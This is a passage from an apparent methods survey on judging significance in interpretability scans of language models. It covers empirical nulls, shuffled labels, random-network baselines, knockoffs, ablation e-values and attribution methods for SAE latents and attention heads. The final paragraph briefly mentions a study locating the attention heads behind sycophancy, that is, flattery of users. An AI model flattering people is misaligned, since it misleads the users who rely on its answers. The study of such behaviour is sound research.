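More than half of the discoveries under the pooled null were large schools, whose null scores were spread twice as widely as the pooled null distribution. The pooled null's larger total is not evidence of greater power, because nobody knows which schools are truly unusual. A school with more test scores has a smaller standard error, so modest differences produce larger z-values. The same is true of a latent with more firings, so frequent latents could dominate a shortlist in the same way.

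### Letting fdr vary smoothly

Firing rate is continuous, so any boundary between groups is somewhat arbitrary. Lin and Tokdar (2026), in *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates*, estimate a separate fdr for each value of a covariate x, such as log firing rate:

fdr(z, x) = p₀(x)f₀(z) / f(z | x)

Here f(z | x) is the density of scores among features with covariate x. Their algorithm, PRx, works as follows:

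1. For every value of x, start with a guess at the distribution of true effects, including a lump at exactly zero for null features.
2. Take the scores one at a time. For each, use Bayes' rule to see which effects could have produced it, and shift the guess towards them. The shift is largest for values of x close to the feature's own, and it becomes smaller as more scores accumulate.
3. Repeat with the scores in several different orders, and average the results.
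4. Compute each feature's fdr from the final estimate, and choose the shortlist by the average-fdr rule above.

A two-fold version fits the model on each half of the features and uses it to score the other half. Lin and Tokdar tested this version in three simulations with 1,000 features each and a target false discovery rate of 10%. It found 82%, 69% and 92% of the informative features, compared with 70%, 51% and 78% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Its average false discovery proportion was 10%, 7% and 10%. The version without splitting was slightly more powerful, but its average false discovery proportion reached 12% in a later test with two covariates.

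These gains may not carry over to feature scans. Nearly half of the simulated features were informative, so they offered far more signal to learn from than a typical scan does. In two of the three simulations, ZAP, a rival method that also uses covariates, found the same share of the informative features to within one percentage point.

PRx lets p₀ and the distribution of informative scores depend on x, but it uses the same f₀ for every feature. In the two-width example, it would treat much of the extra spread among frequent latents as signal. An analyst could subtract each group's δ₀ from its scores, divide by its σ₀, and run PRx on the results. However, Lin and Tokdar's proofs do not cover an estimated null, even one shared by all features.

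They did fit a shared empirical null to data on 7,004 pairs of neurons, using the distance between the neurons as one of two covariates. PRx selected 1,112 pairs as firing in synchrony, while an earlier covariate method selected 721. Most disagreements involved neurons close together, which is biologically plausible, but the data cannot show whether the extra discoveries are real.

### Choosing the groups

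Features in smaller groups have more similar nulls, but estimates of those nulls are noisier. With 120 independent scores, the error in σ₀ would be about 0.11, enough to change the null density at z = 4 by a factor of about five. Based on figures from Sun and colleagues, roughly 120 of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B fire on more than 10% of tokens, which is too few to estimate a separate null for them.

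In the constructed dictionary of 32,768 latents, one could reasonably start by dropping those with fewer than 20 expected firings, assuming balanced classes. That leaves about 2,900 latents with 20 to 100 firings and 800 with 100 to 1,000. The 40 most frequent latents could join the second group or be combined with similar latents from neighbouring layers. Efron also suggests using weights instead of fixed groups, so that a feature's fdr depends most on features with similar covariates.

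The choice of groups can hide or reveal a difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, compared its most and least stable latents, matched on firing rate, and found no difference in how interpretable they were. The matching had put both sets at high firing rates, where almost no latents were interpretable. Another measure suggested that the difference was concentrated at lower firing rates.

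Fitting a separate null to a group can also remove real signal. Most of the 198 significant locations in the brain data were in one region, where scores of every size were shifted upwards. Efron fitted a separate null to 1,956 locations there, got N(0.65, 1.44²), and found none of them significant. The shift could have come from the scanner or from a real difference between the children throughout that region, and the separate null removes it in either case.

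The same could happen in a feature scan if the behaviour mainly involves frequent latents or a single layer. Suppose 240 of the 600 informative latents are among the 800 latents that fire 100 to 1,000 times. Those 240 make up less than 2% of the testable latents in a typical multi-layer scan but 30% of the group of 800. By Efron's table, they could widen the group's fitted null to a standard deviation of 1.22 even if the true null is N(0,1).

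Some dense latents may have a real link to the behaviour for a known reason. Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense latents at layer 25 whose activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. In a scan for hedging, a null fitted only to latents like these could make that link look ordinary.

Grouping latents by layer or by firing rate on ordinary text is safer than grouping them by firing rate on prompts with the behaviour, because the latter would partly sort them by score. If one group has a much wider null than its neighbours, the researcher can rescore it on matched prompts, as described earlier for whole scans. If its null is still much wider, the group may contain many informative latents, and using the group's own null would hide them.

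## Nulls from shuffled labels, random networks and synthetic features

An empirical null, whether for a whole scan or for one group of latents, is inaccurate if too many of the central scores come from informative features. To avoid this problem, researchers can instead get the baseline by shuffling the labels, scoring the features of a network with random weights, building artificial copies of the features, or removing each feature and measuring the effect. These methods test different hypotheses, so a latent can pass one test and fail another without either result being wrong.

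| Baseline | What the researcher changes | What counts as a null feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Labels move to other examples | One whose activation is unrelated to the labels |
| Random networks | Random weights replace trained ones | One that scores no higher than features of an untrained network |
| Knockoffs | Each feature gets an artificial copy | One that adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label |
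| Ablation e-values | The researcher removes the feature | One whose removal does not harm the behaviour |

### Shuffled labels and the largest score

Small chat models tend to use a narrow vocabulary when they answer open-ended personal questions. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for latents responsible for this tendency. They gave Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct 20 introspective prompts and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes, and sampled 100 answers to each. About 82% of the introspective answers used words from a small cluster that included "consciousness" and "reality", and almost none of the practical answers did. For each of about 32,000 latents, they compared the mean activation in the 1,633 introspective answers that used these words with the mean in 1,994 practical answers. The largest difference was 31.55.

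To see how large a difference chance could produce, they assigned the answers to groups at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and 95% of them lay between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached the observed 31.55, so the p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 200), or just under 0.005.

Taking the maximum corrects for multiple testing. If no latent has any link to the labels, the real labels are one more random assignment, and the real maximum has a 5% chance of landing among the top 5% of shuffled maxima. A researcher can therefore select every latent above the 95th percentile of those maxima, with at most a 5% chance of any false discovery. Bonferroni gives the same guarantee, but the maximum also accounts for correlation between latents, because each shuffle keeps all the activations from one answer together. Carlson's bootstrap works the same way when k =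 1.

The maximum also needs few shuffles. With 32,768 latents, a separate permutation p-value for each latent would need at least 655,359 shuffles before it could pass a Bonferroni correction.

The latents in this study were ranked by a different score. That score takes each latent's difference, subtracts the average over all latents, and divides by the standard deviation across latents. The top latent, which responds to philosophy of mind, scores 29.49, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random labels produce larger values.

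For example, suppose the largest difference under the real labels is 12 and the standard deviation across latents is 0.4, which gives a score of 30. Shuffling cuts the largest difference to 1.4 but the standard deviation to 0.03, so the score rises to 47. A few latents with large activations will stand out from the rest under any labels. The study therefore used the raw difference for the permutation test. Dividing each latent's difference by its own standard error, as a t-test does, would also avoid the problem.

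The largest raw difference, 31.55, belongs to a latent that ranks 15th on the standardised score. The philosophy latent's raw difference is 11.87, well above the largest shuffled maximum of 3.34. However, the shuffles treated answers to the same prompt as independent. If two answers to one prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the design-effect formula implies that shuffling whole prompts would give maxima about 4.6 times as large, with an average of 6.5 and a top value of about 15. The latent with the largest raw difference would still be a clear discovery, but the philosophy latent would not.

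The hypothesis is also easy to reject because the two groups differ in topic, so the test shows only that some latents distinguish philosophical answers from recipes. The 367 introspective answers without the cluster words are closer in topic and would make a better comparison. The ranking score includes this comparison, but the permutation test does not.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, as well as a harder one that correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix.

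Its demonstration uses Google's text model BERT with random weights. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They correlated the main directions of variation at each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple testing, and they expect that these weak correlations would not survive a correction.

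A linear probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than guessing. A correction would not necessarily remove this result, because a random network's activations can contain real information about its input. The network turns each word into a fixed pattern of numbers, so a review that contains "awful" produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful". The probe can learn to predict sentiment from that difference, even though the network is untrained.

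The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record how well it does, for example the accuracy of a probe.
2. Randomise the network's weights, apply the same method and record the result.
3. Repeat step 2 B times.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that did at least as well) / (B + 1).

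With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with B = 100 it is 0.0099.

The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For this task, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

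These results show that a linear probe on averaged activations does about as well on an untrained BERT as on a trained one, presumably because individual words reveal much of the sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech. BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything, while randomising everything tests whether training as a whole does.

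### Random networks in a feature scan

For a scan, each random network would need its own SAE. That SAE's latents would not correspond to the trained model's latents, so the natural comparison is between the highest scores in each network. The labels should still come from the trained model's behaviour, because a random network cannot write correct code or hedge an answer.

The random-network baseline captures some differences between prompt sets that shuffling removes. If prompts with the behaviour are longer or use different words, some of the random network's latents will score highly because of that. The baseline is less likely to capture a difference that only a trained network can represent well, such as sarcasm.

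SAEs trained on random networks can look surprisingly good. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four other versions. Two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the original embeddings. The third was the model at its random initialization, before training. The fourth kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so no word had a consistent meaning.

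For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the latent. In the largest model, scores on this task were similar for the trained network and the networks with random weights, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

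Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few words at every layer, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. Even a random network could produce a latent that responds only to "perhaps". Such a latent is easy to explain and would score highly in a scan for hedging.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and kept the language model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction in the model's activations. In separate variants, they froze the encoder at random values, froze the decoder at random values, or limited how far the decoder's directions could move from their random starting points. They compared these SAEs with ordinary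 ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random, because the rest of the SAE still trains in each one. The limited-movement version also allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Even so, the results show that good scores on these measures do not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features.

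In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design recovered 43%.

In a scan, a partly random SAE is a baseline for the dictionary rather than for the behaviour. A latent with a random direction can have a real correlation with hedging, because the model's activations contain information about hedging whichever directions the SAE uses. If the partly random SAE scores as high as the trained one, the trained SAE's top latents may still predict the behaviour, but there is less reason to treat them as units that the model uses.

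### When every feature passes a shuffle test

In some data, almost anything can beat a shuffled baseline. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs on networks that learn to solve physical equations, such as those for heat flow or shock waves. These networks take a position and a time and predict a quantity such as temperature. The paper correlated each SAE latent with known physical quantities over a grid of 20,000 points.

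Both the physical quantities and the latents vary smoothly across the grid, and two smooth patterns can easily have a strong correlation by chance. Shuffling a quantity's values across the grid destroys its smoothness, so the shuffled versions have almost no correlation with any latent. Every smooth quantity passed this test by more than five standard deviations. Shuffling labels across the tokens of a document fails as a null for the same reason.

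Patil and colleagues therefore used other networks as the baseline. For each equation, they trained an SAE on each of five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on different equations, then repeated the whole analysis. A result counted if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the results from these 20 networks. The best latent passed for 13 of 25 quantities, and a linear probe on the whole layer passed for 16.

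No latent in the heat network passed for any of the three quantities, although the network's predictions had an error of only 0.1%. The solution is a smooth bump that almost any network can represent, so beating the baseline is nearly impossible. A network that failed to solve an equation for fast-moving waves, with an error of 98%, had latents that passed for all four quantities. Passing shows that a network differs from the baseline networks, not that it has learned the right solution.

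The clearest results came from quantities that an unrelated network would not be expected to represent. A probe explained 66% of the variation in the diffusion term of one equation, compared with a threshold of 7% from the other networks. The researchers then registered five predictions before training networks on three new equations. All five held, including one that a simple quantity, the size of the solution, would not beat the baseline by the required margin.

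### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that is as similar to it as possible but adds no information about the label. Researchers generate knockoffs for all the latents together, and the copies must have two properties:

- Swapping any set of latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged. The copy of latent 7 is therefore related to latent 8 in the same way as latent 7 itself.
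- Given the real latents, the copies are independent of the label. Generating them without using the labels ensures this.

The researcher then predicts the label with a regression that includes both the latents and their copies. If latent j has the coefficient βⱼ and its copy has the coefficient β̃ⱼ, the knockoff statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A large positive W means that the regression relied on the real latent much more than on the copy. A null latent and its copy are interchangeable, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many null latents have W at or above t. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest t for which

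(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every latent with W of at least t. For example, if 60 latents have W of 0.2 or more and four have W of −0.2 or less, the estimated false share is 5/60, or 8%. This is low enough for a target of q = 0.1.

If the copies have the two properties, this rule controls the FDR in finite samples, whatever the correlations between latents. The extra 1 in the numerator is necessary for the guarantee, but it also means the rule can never select fewer than 1/q latents, which is 10 at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05.

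A latent is null here if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents in the regression provide. If two latents always fire together on words such as "terrible", each is null because the other provides the same information. An ordinary scan would count both as informative.

### A sentiment scan with knockoffs

Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The study tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents. This filter did not use the labels, so it does not bias the test. With a target of q = 0.1, the threshold for W was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The knockoff+ rule implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less.

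The copies came from a Gaussian model, which treats the activations as jointly normal. Each copy is a weighted sum of the real activations plus normal noise, with weights that reproduce the means, variances and correlations. But SAE activations are never negative, and many latents are usually zero. The latent with the third-highest W fired on only 5.2% of the sentences. Its copy would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so the two would be easy to tell apart. The swap property therefore fails, and the proof of FDR control, which relies on it, no longer applies.

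It is hard to judge how much this harms the results in practice. A regression on thousands of sentences depends mostly on means and correlations, which the copies reproduce, so the approximation may work well for latents that fire on half of the sentences. It is riskier for a latent that fires on only about 213 sentences. One could check this by generating artificial labels from a known set of latents and counting the false selections.

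Near-duplicate latents are a separate problem because they reduce power. In this construction, the covariance between a latent and its copy is lower than the latent's own variance by s. The study used the same s for every latent, and s could not exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If any two latents are nearly identical, that eigenvalue is close to zero, so every copy is almost the same as its original, and real latents have little chance of scoring higher than their copies.

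The results also come from a single random seed. Generating the copies involves random noise, so another seed would give different values of W and probably a somewhat different shortlist. Running the analysis with 20 seeds would show which of the 129 latents pass consistently. The paper suggests researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but an FDR target does not limit the share of false discoveries in a single shortlist.

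Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The test does not support the claim about the other 75%, because an unselected latent may duplicate another latent or have an effect too small to detect with 4,096 sentences.

The study's figures suggest that some unselected latents are informative. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. If null latents split evenly between positive and negative, about 360 latents are null and about 152 are informative. If 10% of the 129 selected latents are false discoveries, about 116 are informative, so the method missed about 36. This count excludes latents that are informative on their own but redundant.

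The paper also describes the latents with the most negative W as misleading. But about half of all null latents should have a negative W by chance, and the most negative of 512 values will always look extreme.

### E-values from ablations

The fourth method intervenes on the model by ablating a latent, which removes the latent's contribution to the model's activations. A latent is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it makes the model worse at that behaviour. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) tests for this with e-values.

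An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the amount a gambler has after starting with 1 and making fair bets against the null. By Markov's inequality, the chance of ending with 1/α or more is at most α if the null is true, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 5% level.

Here is a constructed example with a simpler bet than a real study might use. Suppose that ablating an irrelevant latent is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of the correct answer. The researcher starts with 1 and ablates the latent on one prompt at a time, multiplying the total by 1.5 if the probability falls and by 0.5 if it rises. If the latent is irrelevant, the average multiplier is 1. If the probability falls on 18 of 20 prompts, the e-value is

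1.5¹⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 369

The researcher can check the total after every prompt and stop at any point. If the null is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is still at most α. With ordinary p-values, repeated checking produces extra false positives.

To test many candidates, Khera uses e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values that Wang and Ramdas introduced in 2022. With K candidates and a target rate α, the rule finds the largest k for which at least k candidates have e-values of K/(kα) or more, and selects those candidates. With 89 candidates and a target of 5%, a candidate selected alone would need an e-value of at least 1,780. If five were selected, each would need at least 356, so the latent in the example could pass only alongside at least four others.

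The proof of FDR control is short, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) shows. If the rule selects R candidates, each has an e-value of at least K/(Rα), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. The false discovery proportion is the sum of 1/R over the selected null candidates, so it is at most

(α/K) × (sum of the e-values of all null candidates)

Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected proportion is at most α times the share of candidates that are null.

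The result holds for any dependence between latents because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the e-value of an individual null candidate can average more than 1, as long as the e-values of all null candidates add up to at most K on average. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg requires stricter p-value cutoffs for the corresponding guarantee.

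Khera first tested the method on artificial data with known answers. With a target of 5%, it made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found features with large effects more often than features with small ones. This suggests the method is conservative and probably misses some real effects.

The second test used GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The method selected six of 89 candidate latents, and five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with a Gaussian model selected none.

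This is not strong evidence against knockoffs. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about a label, while Khera tests whether removing the latent matters. If Khera used the knockoff+ rule at the same 5% target, the rule could only select either no latents or at least 20, so it would almost certainly have selected none even if exactly six were informative.

Ablating every latent in a large dictionary would take a lot of compute. With 32,768 candidates, six selections at a 5% target would each need an e-value above 109,000. In the betting example, this takes at least 29 successes in a row, or about 950,000 ablations if every latent is tested that many times. Researchers can run fewer ablations by dropping latents early when their totals fall, or by choosing candidates with an ordinary scan on separate prompts. Ablation can also miss a latent if other parts of the network compensate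 for its removal.

Latents that pass a test of association often fail an ablation test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how strongly each latent's activations were associated with a particular next token. None of its 16 artificial null features passed this test. The researchers then ablated the 150 latents with the strongest associations in each of four SAEs, using new text. Ablation harmed prediction of the associated token more than prediction of other tokens for 45% of the latents they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of equally active control latents. The association was therefore useful evidence of a causal role, but it did not establish one for any particular latent.

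### When shuffled labels and an empirical null disagree

Suppose a researcher scans 16,384 latents for hedging, using 10,000 independent answers. The shuffled scores follow N(0,1), and the 95th percentile of the largest absolute score is about 4.7, or slightly less if the latents are correlated. The central part of the real score distribution is wider than N(0,1), with a fitted σ₀ of 1.41.

One latent has a z-value of 5.5. It passes the shuffle test easily, because chance alone would almost never produce such a score. Under the empirical null, the score shrinks to 3.9. The researcher should expect one or two of the 16,384 latents to score that far from zero even if all of them belong to the bulk, so this latent is a poor candidate for the shortlist.

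Both results can be correct. The latent's activation probably differs between hedged and confident answers, but so do the activations of many other latents. Thousands of latents could each be weakly related to hedging, or a confounder such as length could cause the differences. New prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

The opposite disagreement occurs when the centre is narrow. If σ₀ is 0.75, a latent with a z-value of 4.0 fails the shuffle test but has a score of 5.3 under the empirical null. The researcher should look at the spread within each shuffled scan. If it varies a lot, and some shuffles are as narrow as the real scan, correlated latents are the likely cause of the narrow centre. It would then be fairer to compare the real scan only with shuffles of similar spread, and the latent might pass. If every shuffle has a standard deviation near 1, correlation is an unlikely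 explanation, and the researcher should find out what has narrowed the centre before trusting the discovery.

### When random networks and an empirical null disagree

Suppose the same scan, with a σ₀ of 1.41, contains a latent that fires on the word "perhaps" and has a z-value of 12. Its score under the empirical null is 8.5, so it is a clear discovery. The researcher also trains SAEs on 20 random networks and scores their latents on the same answers. In most of these networks, the best latent scores between 11 and 14, because it also responds to "perhaps" or a similar word.

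The empirical null correctly shows that this latent is more strongly linked to hedging than most other latents are, but the random networks show that such a link can arise without any training. The latent's score is therefore no evidence that the model has learned a concept of uncertainty, though the latent might still be useful for detecting hedged answers. To look for evidence of a learned concept, the researcher could test whether the latent also responds to hedges that avoid the usual words, or whether ablating it changes how confident the answers are.

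A latent can also beat the random networks but fail under the empirical null. Suppose the behaviour is sarcasm, which individual words seldom reveal. The best latent in each random network scores between 5 and 8, while the best in the trained model scores 15. But thousands of the trained model's latents have some link to sarcasm, and σ₀ is 4. Dividing by σ₀ reduces the top score to 3.75. About three latents from the bulk should score at least that far from zero, so the empirical null gives no discoveries.

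If the researcher has ruled out confounders and dependent examples, this disagreement suggests that training has spread information about sarcasm over much of the dictionary. No single latent stands out, so the next step would be to train one probe on many latents and compare it with probes on the random networks.

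## Ablation effects, attributions and circuits

An association scan measures how a feature's activity varies with a behaviour. Researchers can also change a component of the model and measure how the output responds. There are three common methods:

- Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average value.
- Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another.
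- Gradient attribution estimates the effect of such a change without making it. It multiplies the change in the activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation, and one backward pass per prompt gives the estimates for every component.

Researchers who score thousands of components again have to decide how high a score must be to count as a discovery. An empirical null could help, but the centre of the histogram means something different for these scores.

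### Noise and zeros

Association scores are noisy because another sample of prompts would give different scores. Ablating a component on one fixed prompt gives the same result every time, so there is no sampling noise for a null distribution to describe. Averaging over prompts brings the noise back. If ablation changes the output by d̄ on average over n independent prompts, with a standard deviation of s between prompts, then

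z = d̄ / (s/√n)

tests whether the average effect over all prompts of this kind is zero.

An active component's average effect is rarely exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly every z-value will be large. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model saw four words followed by the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The rankings of the heads on two separate sets of 100 prompts had a correlation of 0.974. If this were an ordinary correlation, real differences between heads would account for about 97% of the variance in scores. An empirical null fitted to such scores would describe real effects, so a discovery would only mean that a head's effect was unusually large. The same is true of a scan where most features are weakly related to the behaviour.

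SAE latents that never fire on the prompts are an exception, because ablating them changes nothing. As in an association scan, the analyst should drop them before fitting the null, or their zeros will make it too narrow.

Other zeros come from the choice of metric. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task its accuracy was 99.5%, and an ablation could make the model less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer still varies in both cases, so it is a better basis for scores.

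Taking absolute values causes a different problem. If an ablation raises the log-probability by 0.1 on half of prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the average signed effect is 0 but the average absolute effect is 0.1. Absolute scores have no symmetric peak around zero to fit a normal curve to. Keeping the sign of each effect avoids this.

Calibrating against a null cannot correct an ablation that removes the wrong thing. Huang found code that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

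### Heavy tails

Published studies mostly give summary figures for ablation effects, but these suggest that a few components have very large effects. Ablating Huang's top five heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for random heads was 0.029. These figures imply that the top five heads account for about half of the net effect of all 144. Some heads had negative effects, meaning the model did better without them.

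*Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studied how a model uses a name in its prompt, also found head effects of both signs, but they were less concentrated. The top ten heads contributed 29% of the total positive effect and the top twenty 44%. In *WISH* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the sorted head scores drop steeply and then flatten into a long tail, and the method keeps the heads above the bend. The number of heads kept therefore depends on the data, but the method gives no error rate, and the sorted scores of pure noise can have a similar bend.

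Heavy tails also make the standard deviation a poor unit for measuring effects. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared sets of neurons associated with particular concepts with random sets of the same size, at three points in a model's training. At the two later points, a few random sets included neurons on which the model depended heavily. The spread of the random effects kept growing as more sets were drawn, so the paper reported each effect as a difference from the random average. It also ranked each concept's set against 320 random sets, which does not require a normal distribution. At the end of training, 8 of the 16 concept sets had larger effects than all 320.

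An empirical null, at least in its usual form, requires an assumption about the shape of the null distribution. If the tails are heavy, a normal curve fitted to the centre can predict far too few extreme scores, and the analyst would then report ordinary components as unusual.

Attributions for steering may be better suited to an empirical null. A latent's attribution is the dot product of its unit-length direction with the average gradient g. Every latent has a score, even one that never fires. If the directions were random relative to g, the scores would be close to normal, with a standard deviation of |g|/√D in a space of D dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, D is 2,304, so the standard deviation would be |g|/48. A high score would mean steering along the latent changes the output more than steering in most directions. Real SAE directions are not random, however, so a researcher would need to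 check the shape of the histogram of scores first.

### Components that compensate for each other

Components that do the same job, such as the redundant neurons described earlier, can each have almost no effect when ablated alone, because the others compensate. Their scores then fall in the centre of the histogram, even though ablating them together would damage the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and notes that researchers have named the compensation the "hydra effect". A score near zero shows only that the model does not need that component while the others remain. The zero assumption fails if many such components matter jointly.

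*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a search for heads that determine which panel of an image a vision-language model turns to next. Zeroing up to 64 of the top heads left the model's choice unchanged in 87% to 99% of cases. Patching such heads, by copying in their outputs from another input, changed the choice in up to 33.5% of cases, compared with at most 0.5% for random heads. Patching can reveal a role that ablation misses because it supplies conflicting information instead of only removing some.

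Ablating larger sets can also reveal effects that scans of single heads miss. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied how Pythia-410M continues repeated sequences. The model's accuracy fell from 3.7% to 0.85% without three of the relevant heads, 0.10% without eight, and zero without eleven. Removing one head alone halved accuracy, so scans of single heads can still detect some effects.

But the compute needed to ablate every set of heads grows quickly with the number of heads. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests all 31 non-empty subsets of five heads. With 20 heads, there would be more than a million. For its wider search, the study zeroes 32 random heads at a time, repeats this 256 times, and uses a sparse regression to estimate which heads caused the damage.

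Redundancy can be too easy an explanation for an ablation that has little effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 heads of a gene-activity model by how well their attention patterns matched known gene regulation. Disrupting the top five or ten heads barely changed how well the model predicted the effects of switching genes off, with an AUROC of about 0.70. The paper attributes this to distributed redundancy, but the result would look the same if those heads had nothing to do with the prediction.

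### Why association does not determine the effect of an intervention

If two latents always have the same activation on natural text, the output might depend on the first, the second or their average, and the data would be identical in all three cases. Raising only the first latent by 1 could change the output by 1, 0 or 0.5, and no analysis of the data could determine which.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let F(x) be the model's output when the activations are x, and let ζ be a direction in which the observed activations do not vary. Now replace F with

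F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

where x₁ is one of the observed activations. The outputs on the observed prompts stay the same, and so does every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient. But the average effect of an intervention changes by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average change that the intervention makes to the activations. If any part of ū lies outside the directions in which the data vary, this term can take any value. The data then determine neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

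This applied to nearly all of the steering they tested, because they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, which vary in at most ten directions. A scan of thousands of prompts would cover many more directions. The theorem also concerns only what can be inferred from activations and outputs, and anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient.

Guo and colleagues ablated one latent at a time in four language models and compared the result with predictions from the gradient and from a linear probe fitted to natural activations. When the ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%.

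The probe did worse than chance because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It read activations only at the last token, so it predicted no effect for latents that fired only at earlier tokens. A separate comparison covers 331 latent–task pairs for which both the probe and the gradient predicted a non-negligible average effect. They agreed on the sign for 217 of these pairs (66%). Even when they agreed, the probe typically predicted an effect 7 to 11 times as large as the gradient did.

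The gradient estimate is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered latents by five times their highest observed activation, the estimate was usually wrong by more than half its size.

A latent can be significantly associated with a task after correction for multiple testing and still have almost no effect on the answer when ablated. Guo and colleagues selected 756 latent–task pairs using a feature-importance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For 208 of them (28%), the estimated effect of ablation was at most a thousandth of a standard deviation of the answer's log-probability. In one example, ablating the top-ranked latent for naming a country's language raised the probability that Gemma-2-9B would answer "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

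They also chose sets of up to ten latents by different scores and ablated them on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. The attribution sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance test in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was not statistically significant.

The same mismatch occurs with attention heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found that ablating two heads expected to serve particular kinds of flattery had almost no effect. It identified the head most specific to sycophancy only through ablation.

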